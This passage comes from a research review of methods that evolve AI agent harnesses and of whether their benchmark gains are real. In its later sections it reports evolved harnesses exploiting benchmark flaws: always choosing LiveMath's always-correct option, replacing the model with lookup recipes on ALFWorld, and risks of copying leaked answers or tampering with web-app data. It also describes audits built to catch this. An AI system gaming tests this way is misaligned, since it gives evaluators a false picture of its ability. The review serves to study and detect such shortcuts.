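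Comparisons can narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose a failed repair involved eight parts of the spreadsheet agent's harness, one of which is faulty. Suppose also that the evolver fixes a faulty part 80% of the time when it examines that part. If it picks one of the eight at random, its chance of success is 0.8 × 1/8 = 10%. Now suppose a second failed repair shares only two of those parts with the first. If the same fault caused both failures, the chance rises to 0.8 × 1/2 = 40%. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but the proof assumes that the comparisons are sound. In their simulations they set the size of the advantage by hand, and when they set it to zero, their system did no better than the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

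In the real comparison, the Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Mendel Gödel Machine used the same starting agent and the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each created 24 new agents and made 200 attempts at tasks, or about eight per agent. On SWE-bench Verified, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 78.3%. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 93.2%.

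These results come from the 60-task sets used for the search, but the Polyglot improvement was not limited to them. The Mendel agent scored 93.3% on all 225 Polyglot tasks. Liu, Liu and colleagues also ran both Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of software repairs. The original agent scored 16.7%, the Huxley agent 13.3% and the Mendel agent 26.7%. Both searches used archives and had equal budgets, yet only the Mendel agent outscored the original on SWE-bench Pro. This suggests that the information given to the evolver can matter more than whether the system has an archive.

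The ablation gives some support to having several lineages. The Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 74.6% without comparisons between lineages, and to 79.7% without comparisons between tasks. But 74.6% is also lower than the 77.9% of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which makes neither kind of comparison. It would be odd for one useful feature to be worse than none, so differences of a few points here are probably noise. Liu and colleagues say that cost limited the number of repeat runs.

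In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) go further and have the evolver learn from the entire population. In their method, Population-Centered Evolution (PCE), a model compares all the recorded attempts at a task and writes the evolver a short summary with a count of the outcomes, an observation of up to 60 words, and up to three files to inspect. For one SWE-bench task, the summary covered 17 attempts, of which six succeeded, ten submitted no code change, and one changed only the tests. PCE had not grouped the attempts by cause of failure, but the evolver still found a recurring cause when it checked the parent's code, which allowed the agent to finish without producing a change. The evolver then added a check and a limited number of repair attempts.

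The comparison method was Group-Evolving Agents (GEA), in which a small group of parents share their records. Both methods used the same models, starting harness, parent-selection rule and number of rounds. Yan, Hou and colleagues ran each method twice on SWE-bench Verified and three times on Polyglot, and every PCE run reached a higher search score than every GEA run. They then took one winner per method and benchmark and tested it on held-out tasks:

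| Tasks | Original harness | GEA | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 search tasks | 56.7% | 66.3% | 70.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 140 held-out tasks | 50.0% | 70.0% | 72.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 held-out tasks from 12 projects | 53.3% | 65.3% | 70.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 search tasks | 72.3% | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Polyglot, 165 held-out tasks | 62.4% | 90.3% | 97.0% |

The scores on the search tasks are averages of five new runs after the search, so they contain little selection noise. The SWE-bench winners had scored about five points higher during the search. Both methods improved on the original harness by more on the held-out tasks than on the search tasks, even for the tasks from 12 projects, although all 60 search tasks came from just two. PCE found better harnesses, but these tests show no sign of overfitting by either method that it could have reduced.

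Diversity also seems to contribute little to PCE's advantage. In two of the three Polyglot runs, a single early agent was a parent of nearly every later one. In each run, the largest improvement came from a parent that scored below its population's median. Yan and colleagues conclude that the method "does not rely on a diverse population" or on an agent with a rare skill.

Access to more records was not enough either. The best Polyglot search score was 93.3% when the evolver received a separate summary of each agent's attempt, and between 98.3% and 100% when the summaries compared the whole population. Each variant ran only once, but the gap appeared by the third round in all of them.

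Yan, Hou and colleagues were motivated by the fact that a population can solve more tasks than its best member. In one GEA run, the agents together solved nine more of the 60 search tasks than the best agent did. The agents may have had different skills, but luck can produce the same pattern even when their skills are identical. When Yan, Hou and colleagues ran GEA's best Polyglot agent five times, it solved 92% of the tasks on average, but it solved every task at least once.

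To separate the two, researchers can compare a diverse group with one agent that gets the same number of attempts. Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, did this with models instead of harnesses. They used a quality-diversity method to create new language models by merging the weights of existing ones, and selected groups that together solved as many practice tasks as possible. On benchmarks that the search had not used, they counted a question as solved if any model in the group answered it correctly. Groups of three scored 2.5 percentage points higher than one general-purpose model with three attempts, and groups of eight scored 2.0 points higher than the same model with eight. These are averages over four model families, and most of the advantage came from one, DeepSeek V1 7B. For the other three, the average advantage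 was 0.1 points with three models and 0.4 points with eight.

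## Tests on unseen tasks from the same benchmark

When the search and test tasks come from the same benchmark, the tasks differ but their authors, format and grader are the same. A gain on the unseen tasks therefore shows that the harness suits the benchmark as a whole, not just the tasks used in the search. The harness could still rely on a quirk of the whole benchmark, like the errors in column F.

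Tests on unseen tasks from the same benchmark have produced conflicting results. HarnessBank kept most of its gains, whereas a study of a different search found no gain.

### HarnessBank's seven sealed tests

Luo and colleagues ran a separate search on each of seven benchmarks. They then scored the chosen harness on unseen tasks, with three attempts per task. Gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Search gain | Test gain | z | Retention |
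|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 36 | 6.3 | 9.3 | 2.71 | 147% |
| LiveCode | 39 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 2.65 | 86% |
| Omni-MATH | 100 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 3.66 | 115% |
| BrowseComp+ | 65 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 3.96 | 88% |
| GDPval | 58 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 2.13 | 109% |
| AppWorld | 168 | 17.8 | 15.4 | 6.44 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 26 | 13.9 | 5.1 | 0.78 | 37% |

Luo and colleagues state the number of test tasks only for AppWorld and SWE-bench Verified. The other five numbers are the smallest that could produce the percentages they report. For Terminal-Bench 2, that number is 36, which added to the 53 search tasks equals the full benchmark of 89.

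Six of the seven gains are statistically significant, ranging from 9.2 to 15.4 points. The seventh, on SWE-bench Verified, is inconclusive. Sealing the tests accounts for the many candidates within each search, but Luo and colleagues do not correct for testing seven gains. Under Holm's method, a standard correction, five gains would remain significant and the one on GDPval would not.

The AppWorld gain looks the most secure, though its z-value may overstate the evidence for it. When Luo and colleagues reran the original harness on AppWorld, its score changed by about nine points. Luck on individual attempts should mostly cancel out over a benchmark of this size, so something may have affected whole runs at once, which the z-value doesn't account for. The gain is still well above nine points.

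*Raven* (2026), a later paper also from EverMind AI, repeats the seven test gains without new runs. It adds that the original paper does not record every setting of each search, such as which tasks each screening used, so reconstructing the searches would require the run records.

### Why retention is unstable

The last column of the table shows retention, the test gain divided by the search gain. A harness that had only memorised its search tasks would have a retention near zero. Luo and colleagues rightly rely mainly on the test gains and treat retention as supporting evidence.

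Retention is the test gain divided by the search gain, both of which are noisy, and it is most erratic when the search gain is small. The 147% retention on Terminal-Bench 2 is weak evidence that the harness improved more on new tasks than on the ones it was tuned on, because the search gain was not statistically significant (z = 1.60). The z-values imply standard errors of about 3.9 points for the search gain and 3.4 for the test gain. If the true search gain were 10 points and the true test gain 6, each would be about one standard error from the reported figure, and the true retention would be 60%.

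The test gain on SWE-bench Verified has a standard error of 6.5 points, so a retention of 37% is compatible with a true gain of either zero or the full 13.9 points.

The figures in the table come from the first version of the paper, *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (July 2026), in which retention ranged from 86% to 147% on the six benchmarks with significant gains. The revision, *HarnessBank*, reports essentially the same test gains, but retention of 65% to 148% on those benchmarks and 37% on SWE-bench Verified. If the test gains did not change, at least one search gain must have grown by about a third.

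Dividing the total of the seven test gains by the total of the seven search gains gives a steadier figure. It is 89% in the first version and would be somewhat lower in the revision. This is good evidence that HarnessBank's harnesses did not depend heavily on particular search tasks. It doesn't show that the archive was the reason, because all seven searches used it.

### A search that gained nothing

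Wang and colleagues got a very different result in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They tested the search method of Lin and colleagues, which has no quality-diversity archive. They disabled the part that looks for ready-made harnesses elsewhere, so that any gain would have to come from the search.

Wang and colleagues divided the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for validation and 34 for the test. Each search was limited to five harnesses and ran each one once per task. They picked the harness with the best validation score and averaged the test results over two runs.

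| Model | Original harness | Evolved harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% | −1.4 |

This test is small, like DarwinX's test on 41 TerminalWorld tasks. Two runs of 34 tasks make 68 attempts per harness, so each attempt changes the score by 1.5 points. If attempts vary about as much as they did in HarnessBank's Terminal-Bench test, each change in the table has a standard error of roughly four points. The study could therefore have missed a three-point gain, but it is unlikely to have missed a nine-point gain on all three models.

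Wang and colleagues conclude that the search overfitted severely, but their other results suggest that it produced little improvement even on its own tasks. An overfitted search would have produced a large gain on those tasks and lost it on unseen ones. When the researchers used all 89 tasks for both the search and the final score, the evolved harness averaged 69.7%, against 67.6% for the original. Picking the luckiest of five equally good harnesses could easily produce a gain of that size.

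The edits were mostly sensible. The evolver added instructions for the agent to produce its output early and to copy fragile files before changing them, and it wrote code that stopped the agent from finishing while output was missing or unchecked. But a core of hard tasks remained unsolved. Wang and colleagues think that these tasks demand reasoning the models can't do, and that the growing number of instructions may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

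### The same budget spent on repeated attempts

Wang and colleagues also tested whether parallel sampling with the original harness would have been a better use of the computation. They gave both methods five rounds.

In one experiment, neither parallel sampling nor harness evolution had access to the benchmark's tests. The model chose the best of its own five attempts, and the evolver had no information about which tasks the agent had solved. Across the three models, parallel sampling averaged 72.3%, a single attempt 68.2%, and the evolved harness 67.4%.

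In another experiment, both methods could use the tests. Parallel sampling averaged 82.0%, while the evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks in a single attempt. This comparison favours sampling, because a task counts as solved for sampling if any of the five attempts passes, and users rarely have a perfect test for a new task. The fairer figure for harness evolution is the share of tasks that at least one of its attempts solved, which was 79.0%, or 3 points below sampling.

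Harness search and sampling can have the same budget in an experiment but need different amounts of compute afterwards. A harness takes one search to produce and can then help with every later task, while sampling needs five attempts at each task. For someone with thousands of tasks, a harness that raised the score by four points would use much less compute than sampling, but Wang and colleagues' search did not find one.

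HarnessBank does better in a comparison of this kind. With three attempts per task and a perfect choice among them, the evolved harness beat the original on all seven benchmarks, by between 5.6 and 15.4 points. It can therefore solve tasks that the original fails with the same number of attempts. On LiveCode and Omni-MATH, one attempt with the evolved harness beat the best of three with the original (71.8% against 66.7%, and 66.0% against 65.0%). On the other five benchmarks, the best of three with the original would have beaten one attempt with the evolved harness. These comparisons match the number of attempts but not the computation within each attempt, and some of HarnessBank's repairs add steps.

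### Games, where adaptation helped

Wang and colleagues suspected that a better harness could add little on Terminal-Bench, because a command line and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks a model can solve. They therefore tried video games, which are unfamiliar to the models and give detailed feedback.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual puzzle games in which the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent used relative to a human. If a human needed 20 actions and the agent 40, the agent gets (20/40)² = 25% for that level. Wang and colleagues ran 25 games with a limit of 2,000 actions per game. Letting the agent rewrite its own harness as it played raised the average score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8, and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

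Much of the gain came from small programs the agents wrote for themselves. In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra kept misreading symbols on the screen. When it could change only its written notes, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

The improvement was smaller on five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench. At 12 hours per game, the average score rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

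These results show that rewriting a harness can be a good use of computation. Each harness adapted to the game it was playing, which is the goal if a player only wants to win that game. But Wang and colleagues did not try the harnesses on other games, so the results provide little evidence about overfitting.

### A ban on task-specific edits

A search can also try to prevent overfitting directly by restricting what the evolver may write. *Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, called HarnessCompass. The system keeps one current harness instead of an archive, and replaces it only when a new version scores higher on the search tasks.

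HarnessCompass adds three things to the usual loop:

- A generalisation gate forbids edits that mention a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair. The evolver has to ask of each edit, "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?"
- The task agent reports where the harness got in its way, once before it learns whether it passed and once after. The system keeps a complaint only if the record of the attempt supports it.
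- Each round produces two new harnesses, one with changes to the code and one with changes to the written guidance. The system starts from the better of the two and adds the useful edits from the other.

Zhang and colleagues used 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified for the search and held out the other 450, by far the largest held-out test of a harness search described here. The task model was GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning turned off. They compared HarnessCompass with the method of Lin and colleagues and added its three features one at a time:

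| Harness | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0% | 51.6% | – |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 63.0% | 54.7% | 34% |
| Gate only | 62.0% | 58.4% | 85% |
| Gate and agent's reports | 66.0% | 55.8% | 35% |
| Full HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% | 73% |

The full system gained 8.8 points on the held-out tasks, too much to be luck on a test of this size. The frozen harness also helped a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

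The most informative comparison is between the two searches without the agent's reports. Lin and colleagues' method and the version with only the gate had almost the same search score, but the gate's harness scored 3.7 points higher on the held-out tasks, as one would expect if the gate prevented overfitting. Adding the agent's reports then raised the search score by four points and lowered the held-out score by 2.6, which looks like overfitting. But these changes are small. Four points on the search set is two tasks, and 2.6 points on the held-out set is about 12. A second search with the same settings might well have ended differently.

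If the pattern holds, it matters for the case for archives, because HarnessCompass seems to have limited overfitting while keeping only one line of descent. Its gate also addresses overfitting more directly, since an evolver that checked whether the rule about column F would help with spreadsheets from an unknown source might reject it. This depends on the evolver's judgement, because the gate is an instruction in its prompt. Rejecting such a rule would also not improve the score on a test within one benchmark. Here the search and held-out tasks come from the same 12 projects, and Django alone supplies 231 of the 500 tasks, so a habit that suits only Django's code would raise the scores on both sets.

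### Falling back to the original agent

Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026), in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, put the safeguard in the selection rule. Their system, RSEA, adds evolved text to the prompt of an otherwise unchanged agent. The text consists of a general strategy, a list of skills and a playbook of procedures. RSEA works as follows:

1. Score the original agent, with no added text, on a validation set. Record it as the best version.
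2. Run the current version on the search tasks and have the model rewrite all three parts of the text.
3. Score the rewrite on the validation set. If it does at least as well as the current version, continue from it.
4. If it scores strictly higher than the best version so far, record it as the new best.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the best version.

RSEA returns the original agent if no rewrite beats it. This happened on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where every rewrite lowered the validation score. RSEA's final score of 0.437 was therefore about the same as the original's 0.429. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that rewrites its notes as it goes and never checks them on separate tasks, fell to 0.136.

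On ALFWorld, RSEA solved 69.3% of the test tasks with a small Qwen model, compared with 64.6% for the original agent (p = 0.015). This p-value is somewhat too low because the calculation treats five attempts at the same task as independent evidence. Dynamic Cheatsheet did slightly better, at 70.7%. Checking on separate tasks thus lowered performance only a little, if at all, on ALFWorld and prevented a very poor result on WebShop.

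Nguyen and colleagues call the rule "monotone-safe", but the guarantee covers only the validation score. On τ-bench, where the agent serves simulated retail customers, the best validation score rose from 20% to 36% during the search. The resulting agent solved 40.0% of 60 test tasks, one task fewer than the original agent's 41.7%, so none of the 16-point validation gain appeared there. On 30 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, RSEA also solved one fewer than the original agent.

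Nguyen and colleagues tested the value of separate validation tasks by running RSEA on ALFWorld without them and selecting on the search tasks instead. The selected agent solved 100% of the search tasks but 66.7% of the test tasks, which they describe as severe overfitting. With the validation tasks, RSEA reached 67.3% on the test, and the original agent reached 63.6%. Selecting on the search tasks therefore made the search score a poor predictor of the test score, but it produced an almost equally good agent. A method can improve an agent despite a large gap between search and test scores, which is another reason to judge it by its test gain before looking at its retention.

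### Why the results differ

HarnessBank gained 9.3 points on unseen tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, but Wang and colleagues' search gained nothing on the repaired version of the same benchmark. Several differences between the studies could explain this gap, and the experiments test only some of them.

One difference is the strength of the model. HarnessBank used a fairly small model that solved 36% of the test tasks at the start, while Wang and colleagues' models solved between 54% and 72%. Luo and colleagues expect harness evolution to help models of middling ability most, because the strongest ones have fewer failures to repair. Wang and colleagues' three models do not fit this pattern, because the weakest of them did worst. But each of those models also acted as its own evolver, whereas HarnessBank had Claude Opus 4.8 write the edits. A weak task agent may benefit only when a strong evolver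 writes the edits, and these experiments do not separate the effect of the task agent's strength from that of the evolver's.

The results with GPT-5.4 are easier to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues found that Lin and colleagues' method gained 3.1 points on 450 held-out tasks. Wang and colleagues tested a very similar method with the same model, though on another benchmark and with reasoning turned on, but their 34 test tasks were too few to detect a gain of that size.

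The kind of failure may matter more than the model's overall strength, because a single repair can raise the score a lot if one mistake causes most failures. On Terminal-Bench, HarnessBank mainly diagnosed that the agent finished without verifying its work, and its repair made the agent check first. Wang and colleagues' searches produced similar checks, but these did not improve the score. Their stronger models may have made this mistake less often, and the remaining failures may have had many unrelated causes. Neither study tested this by counting how often each model failed in each way.

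Repeated measurement is another possible explanation. HarnessBank ran its serious candidates three times per task, while Wang and colleagues ran each harness only once. They also chose between harnesses on just ten validation tasks, where one task moves the score by ten points, so their choice was close to random. However, HarnessBank's search on Terminal-Bench 2 picked the same final harness when Luo and colleagues removed the significance gate. Better measurement also can't help if none of the candidates is much good. Rerunning Wang and colleagues' search with more attempts per harness would show whether repeated measurement makes the difference.

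Wang and colleagues tested a longer search by doubling the budget from five harnesses to ten for Claude Opus 4.6, the model on which harness evolution had done best. The change on the test tasks fell from +1.2 to −0.3 points. HarnessCompass needed only five rounds to reach its best result. A longer search alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap, although HarnessBank probably tried more harnesses than even Wang and colleagues' longer search, since it had several candidates in each of its ten rounds.

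## Inspection of what the evolved agents do

A harness can do well on unseen tasks and still be overfitted, as the rule about column F shows. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "benchmark-wide shortcut" for a rule that exploits a flaw in the whole benchmark. A task-specific shortcut, such as a stored answer to file 5, stops working when the tasks change.

Researchers can't tell from test scores alone whether an agent has really improved or has found a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark. To find out, they have to read the evolved harness, or check whether the gain remains when they switch off parts of the harness or alter the benchmark.

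### Harness-Delta Attribution

Ding and colleagues developed Harness-Delta Attribution to split an evolved harness's gain into overfitting, test-time scaling and a remainder. It compares four scores on the same tasks:

- S(original), the score of the harness before evolution
- S(scaled), the score of the original harness when it gets as much computation per task as the evolved one
- S(neutral), the score of the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts disabled
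- S(evolved), the score of the evolved harness as the search returned it

The three parts of the gain are then

O = S(evolved) − S(neutral), for overfitting,

T = S(scaled) − S(original), for test-time scaling,

G = S(neutral) − S(scaled), for the remainder.

When we add them up, S(neutral) and S(scaled) cancel:

O + T + G = S(evolved) − S(original).

An AI agent does most of the analysis by following written instructions, and a person reviews its two main decisions. The agent first tests whether the gain is statistically significant, and it does not attribute a gain that could be noise. It then compares how many model calls or tokens the original and evolved harnesses use. If the evolved harness uses more, the agent gives the original extra attempts to match, for example by taking a majority vote over its answers. If the evolved harness uses no extra computation, T is zero.

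To calculate O, the agent searches the evolved code, prompts and run records for shortcuts. Some, such as constant answers and lookup tables, bypass the model. Others, such as a threshold fitted to the benchmark's statistics, use the model but exploit how the benchmark was built. The agent disables each shortcut with the smallest edit it can make.

Any shortcut the agent misses stays in the neutral version and counts towards G, so Ding and colleagues treat G as an upper bound on improvement that would generalise and O as a lower bound on overfitting.

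In one experiment, evolving a harness for a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 48 search tasks from SWE-bench Verified raised the model's score on those tasks by 27.1 percentage points, or 13 tasks. The evolved harness reported when an edit command had failed to change any file. It also warned the model against patches that added 12 or more lines or deleted eight or more, because the successful fixes in the search set had mostly been short.

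The agent classed the warning about patch size as overfitting, and disabling it removed 23% of the gain. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original. To match this, Ding and colleagues gave the original three attempts per task instead of two and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, which recovered another 23%. The remaining 54% came from changes such as the message about failed edits. In tasks, the sum is

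3 + 3 + 7 = 13.

There are so few tasks that a single one changes a share by about eight percentage points. Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds also makes the estimate of test-time scaling generous.

### Where the gains came from

Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 settings, each combining a benchmark, one of 11 task models and one of three evolution frameworks. Meta-Harness rewrites the harness code and lets the evolver read the code, scores and run records of all earlier candidates. The other two frameworks are SkillOpt, which edits a single skill document, and the method of Lin and colleagues. They used the benchmarks ALFWorld, LiveMath, SWE-bench Verified and CREATE, a creativity benchmark that rewards a large pool of good and varied answers.

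The gain on the search set was statistically significant in 21 settings. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of that gain and test-time scaling for 14%, leaving 32% that neither explains. Overfitting and test-time scaling together made up more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21 settings.

The averages for each benchmark are very different:

| Benchmark | Settings with a significant gain | Overfitting | Test-time scaling | Remainder |
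|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

The overall average of 54% therefore depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since 13 of the 21 settings used ALFWorld or LiveMath. Giving each benchmark equal weight would lower the share for overfitting to 44% and raise the share for scaling to 22%. Neither the 54% nor the 44% measures how much harness evolution overfits in general.

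On CREATE, the searches mostly found ways to call the model more often. One Meta-Harness design made 20 calls per question, and giving Claude Haiku 4.5 the same computation with the original harness recovered 49% of the gain. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the original harness scaled up in the same way beat the evolved one. SkillOpt can't add model calls, and it produced no significant gain on CREATE. Wang and colleagues similarly found that parallel sampling beat harness evolution on Terminal-Bench when both had the same budget.

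The most encouraging results are on SWE-bench Verified. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Meta-Harness added code that detects when the software can't parse the model's command. This code isn't specific to the benchmark's tasks, and 94% of the 33-point gain was in the remainder. The code resembles HarnessBank's repair for thinking-runaway, which also fixes a fault in how the model and its software work together.

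But a large remainder does not guarantee that a gain will carry over. For two other models on SWE-bench, the agent found no overfitting or scaling, so the whole gain counted as remainder. Both evolved harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Their search gains were only four and six tasks out of 48, so luck is a likely explanation.

Harness-Delta Attribution has no separate term for selection noise. If researchers use the score that won the search and find no shortcuts, any luck in that score is counted in G. If they find a shortcut and score the neutral version in a new run, the new score loses that luck, and the drop looks like overfitting. Rerunning the winner before the comparison would avoid both errors.

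### LiveMath: an answer that was always correct

In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions include an option stating that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. This option is the right answer in all 21, and in all 53 of the 124 test questions that include it. The benchmark's makers added it to prevent guessing by elimination, but choosing it whenever it appears is an easier way to guess.

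All three frameworks found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that looks for the phrase and returns that option without calling the model. SkillOpt made the option the "working default" in its skill document. Lin and colleagues' method added a rule about the pattern to the system prompt.

The held-out test could not expose the shortcut because its questions had the same flaw. With the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, the Meta-Harness agent answered 75 of the 124 test questions correctly (60%). It got all 53 questions with the special option right, but only 22 of the other 71 (31%), where random guessing among five options would give 20%.

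The prompt rule from Lin and colleagues' method is a less clear case. Ding and colleagues describe it as an instruction to pick the option without solving the problem, and they attribute the whole gain of 48.6 points to overfitting. But the part of the prompt they quote is an instruction to choose the option if there is a true statement stronger than the best of the others, which is what the option means. Some of the gain may have come from a better understanding of the question format, which is specific to this benchmark but isn't a way to avoid the mathematics.

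### ALFWorld: an agent that no longer used its model

Meta-Harness reached 100% on ALFWorld's 50 search games with all five task models that Ding and colleagues tried. On average, they attribute 98% of the gain to overfitting.

For the smallest model, the harness grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and stopped calling the model altogether, so its score no longer depended on the model. It had a table of likely places for 47 objects and fixed recipes, such as using the microwave to heat things and the sink to clean them. The code matched the standard wording of each task to a recipe and then followed it.

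It still solved 93.3% of the held-out games. Ding and colleagues had tried to make that test demanding by limiting the search games to three of the six task types and excluding bedrooms. Of the 120 held-out games, 95 involved a new task type or a bedroom.

The evolver's prior knowledge probably explains this. ALFWorld is well known, and the evolver, Claude Opus 4.8, may have learned about it in training. The harness contains a recipe for cooling objects in the fridge, although no game in the search required this. Holding tasks out of the search therefore does not prevent the evolver from using what it already knows about them.

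The held-out test did show that one of the five harnesses, the version for the largest model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), did worse than the original harness on the new games despite its perfect search score.

### Choosing by validation score

Ding and colleagues also tested whether a validation set would help. In the 16 Meta-Harness settings, they showed the evolver each candidate's total validation score but not its results on individual tasks. They then used held-out tasks to compare the candidate that had the best search score with the one that had the best validation score.

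The candidate with the best validation score did better in 10 settings and worse in 6. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The average score rose by 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench, but only 0.8 on LiveMath, and it fell slightly on CREATE.

The small effect on LiveMath is unsurprising because the validation questions contain the same special option. Some of the choices will also have been due to luck, since LiveMath had only 18 validation questions and SWE-bench only 24 validation tasks.

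### Shortcut or useful knowledge?

The share attributed to overfitting depends on where researchers draw the line between a shortcut and a sensible heuristic. The warning about long patches, for example, is hard to classify. Most bug fixes are short in other projects too, and many programmers would give the same advice. But the exact limits of 12 and 8 lines came from the search set and could lead the agent to abandon a longer patch that a bug needs.

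Zhu and colleagues accept an instruction if it uses information that solving the task requires. One of their benchmarks asks questions about US Treasury documents, where amounts may be in thousands or millions of dollars. An instruction to keep track of the unit of every number meets this criterion because any correct solution needs the units, whereas an instruction to look for the unit just before the table relies on how the pages are usually laid out. Zhu and colleagues also accept that a harness may rely on a format if its users can guarantee that format, as with the firm whose accounting software does corrupt column F.

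This rule is workable, but applying it means judging what a task requires. In ALFWorld, the same harness used the fact that microwaves heat food, which is surely part of the task, and relied on the exact wording of the instructions, which is not.

A more important limitation for the case for archives is that none of the three frameworks is a quality-diversity system. Meta-Harness keeps its earlier candidates, but it doesn't sort them by a descriptor or keep the best of each kind. The results show that harness evolution can overfit badly, but not whether a diverse archive would have reduced the overfitting.

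There is little reason to expect that it would have done so on LiveMath. A harness that always picks the special option gets 60% of the search questions right from that rule alone, so it would probably score highest in any archive, like the column F harness. Researchers could test this by running HarnessBank and a single-lineage search on LiveMath with the same evolver and budget, then applying Harness-Delta Attribution to both winners.

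### What changes from task to task

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang and colleagues examined 16 evolved agents. Four came from GEPA, which has a diverse archive and sorts its candidates by the tasks they solve. The researchers ran every agent eight times on each task and counted the tasks it solved at least once.

All 16 evolved agents gained some tasks and lost others compared with the original. One agent whose average success rate rose by 5.2 points gained 13 tasks but lost 10. The four agents from GEPA, which keeps an archive of specialists, together gained 22 tasks and lost 22. The four from Lin and colleagues' method, which has no such archive, gained 36 and lost 17. The methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to test the effect of archives, but GEPA's results show that keeping specialists during the search does not ensure that the final agent retains their abilities.

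Luck explains some of this turnover. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If the same agent made two sets of eight attempts, it would solve the task in only one of the sets almost half the time.

Wang and colleagues read the records for 22 cases in which an agent's success on a task had risen or fallen sharply. Agents that improved were more likely to keep backup files and to carry out dependent steps in the right order. Agents that got worse more often mismatched details such as dates or product conditions, or stopped before the work was complete. Keeping backups and ordering steps correctly are general working habits rather than tricks for a particular benchmark, which is some evidence of real improvement. Eight of the 11 agents whose average success rate rose also cost more per attempt.

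### Checking for leaked answers

A search can also inspect edits before it accepts them. This is especially important in *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which gives the task agent the correct answers to the search tasks to produce examples of successful runs. The evolver compares these with the failed runs to find where the agent went wrong, and could easily copy an answer into the harness.

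A separate model therefore checks every file the evolver has edited. It scores each file from 0 to 1 on the extent to which the edits contain failed questions and their answers, and rejects any file that scores above 0.8 or has more than five new worked examples. After a rejection, the evolver gets an explanation and a limited number of chances to revise the edit.

The full system correctly answered 86.9% of test questions about telecommunications networks, compared with 80.1% without the check. This is only one comparison on one benchmark, but we would expect this drop if copied answers and examples had displaced more general instructions.

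The check looks for material from particular tasks, so it would accept the rule about column F. Zhu and colleagues tested HarnessEvolve for this kind of weakness by changing a benchmark's format but not its questions or answers. If an evolved harness is better at the task itself, it should still outperform the original harness after the change.

They also built CHASE, a system that makes such changes part of the search. After each round, a model called the Challenger looks for a format change that reduces the new harness's gain, such as reordering the fields in a tool's output. Automatic checks reject changes that would alter the task itself. If the gain also shrinks on fresh tasks, CHASE stores the altered benchmark, and later harnesses must not lose more than five points of their gain on it. CHASE therefore also keeps an archive, though it holds benchmarks that reveal harnesses' weaknesses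 rather than the harnesses themselves.

The table gives the gains over the original harness in percentage points, on tasks that neither search had used:

| Benchmark | System | Gain in the usual format | Gain after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Ledger | HarnessEvolve | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Syn-Ledger | CHASE | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | HarnessEvolve | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | CHASE | 11.4 | 10.5 |

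Syn-Ledger is an artificial bookkeeping benchmark. Zhu and colleagues planted its shortcuts themselves, so they could remove all of them. HarnessEvolve lost about three quarters of its gain when the shortcuts were removed, although its score on unseen tasks in the usual format had looked excellent. The comparison with CHASE is harder to interpret because removing the shortcuts also lowered the original harness's score from 82% to 15%, which left far more room for improvement.

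The evidence from SWE-Bench Pro is weaker. It comes from 21 tasks with five attempts each, and HarnessEvolve's loss is five attempts out of 105. CHASE also had an advantage, because it selected its harness partly because the harness kept its gain under this same change of format.

### Audits for cheating

Inspection can also show that an evolved agent cheats less than the original. Zhang and colleagues used DarwinX to evolve a web agent that controls a browser by writing code, which lets it tamper with an application's data without using the application properly. They audited its runs on 1,260 web tasks. A program flagged suspicious runs and a separate model judged those against written rules, leaving any unresolved cases for people to review.

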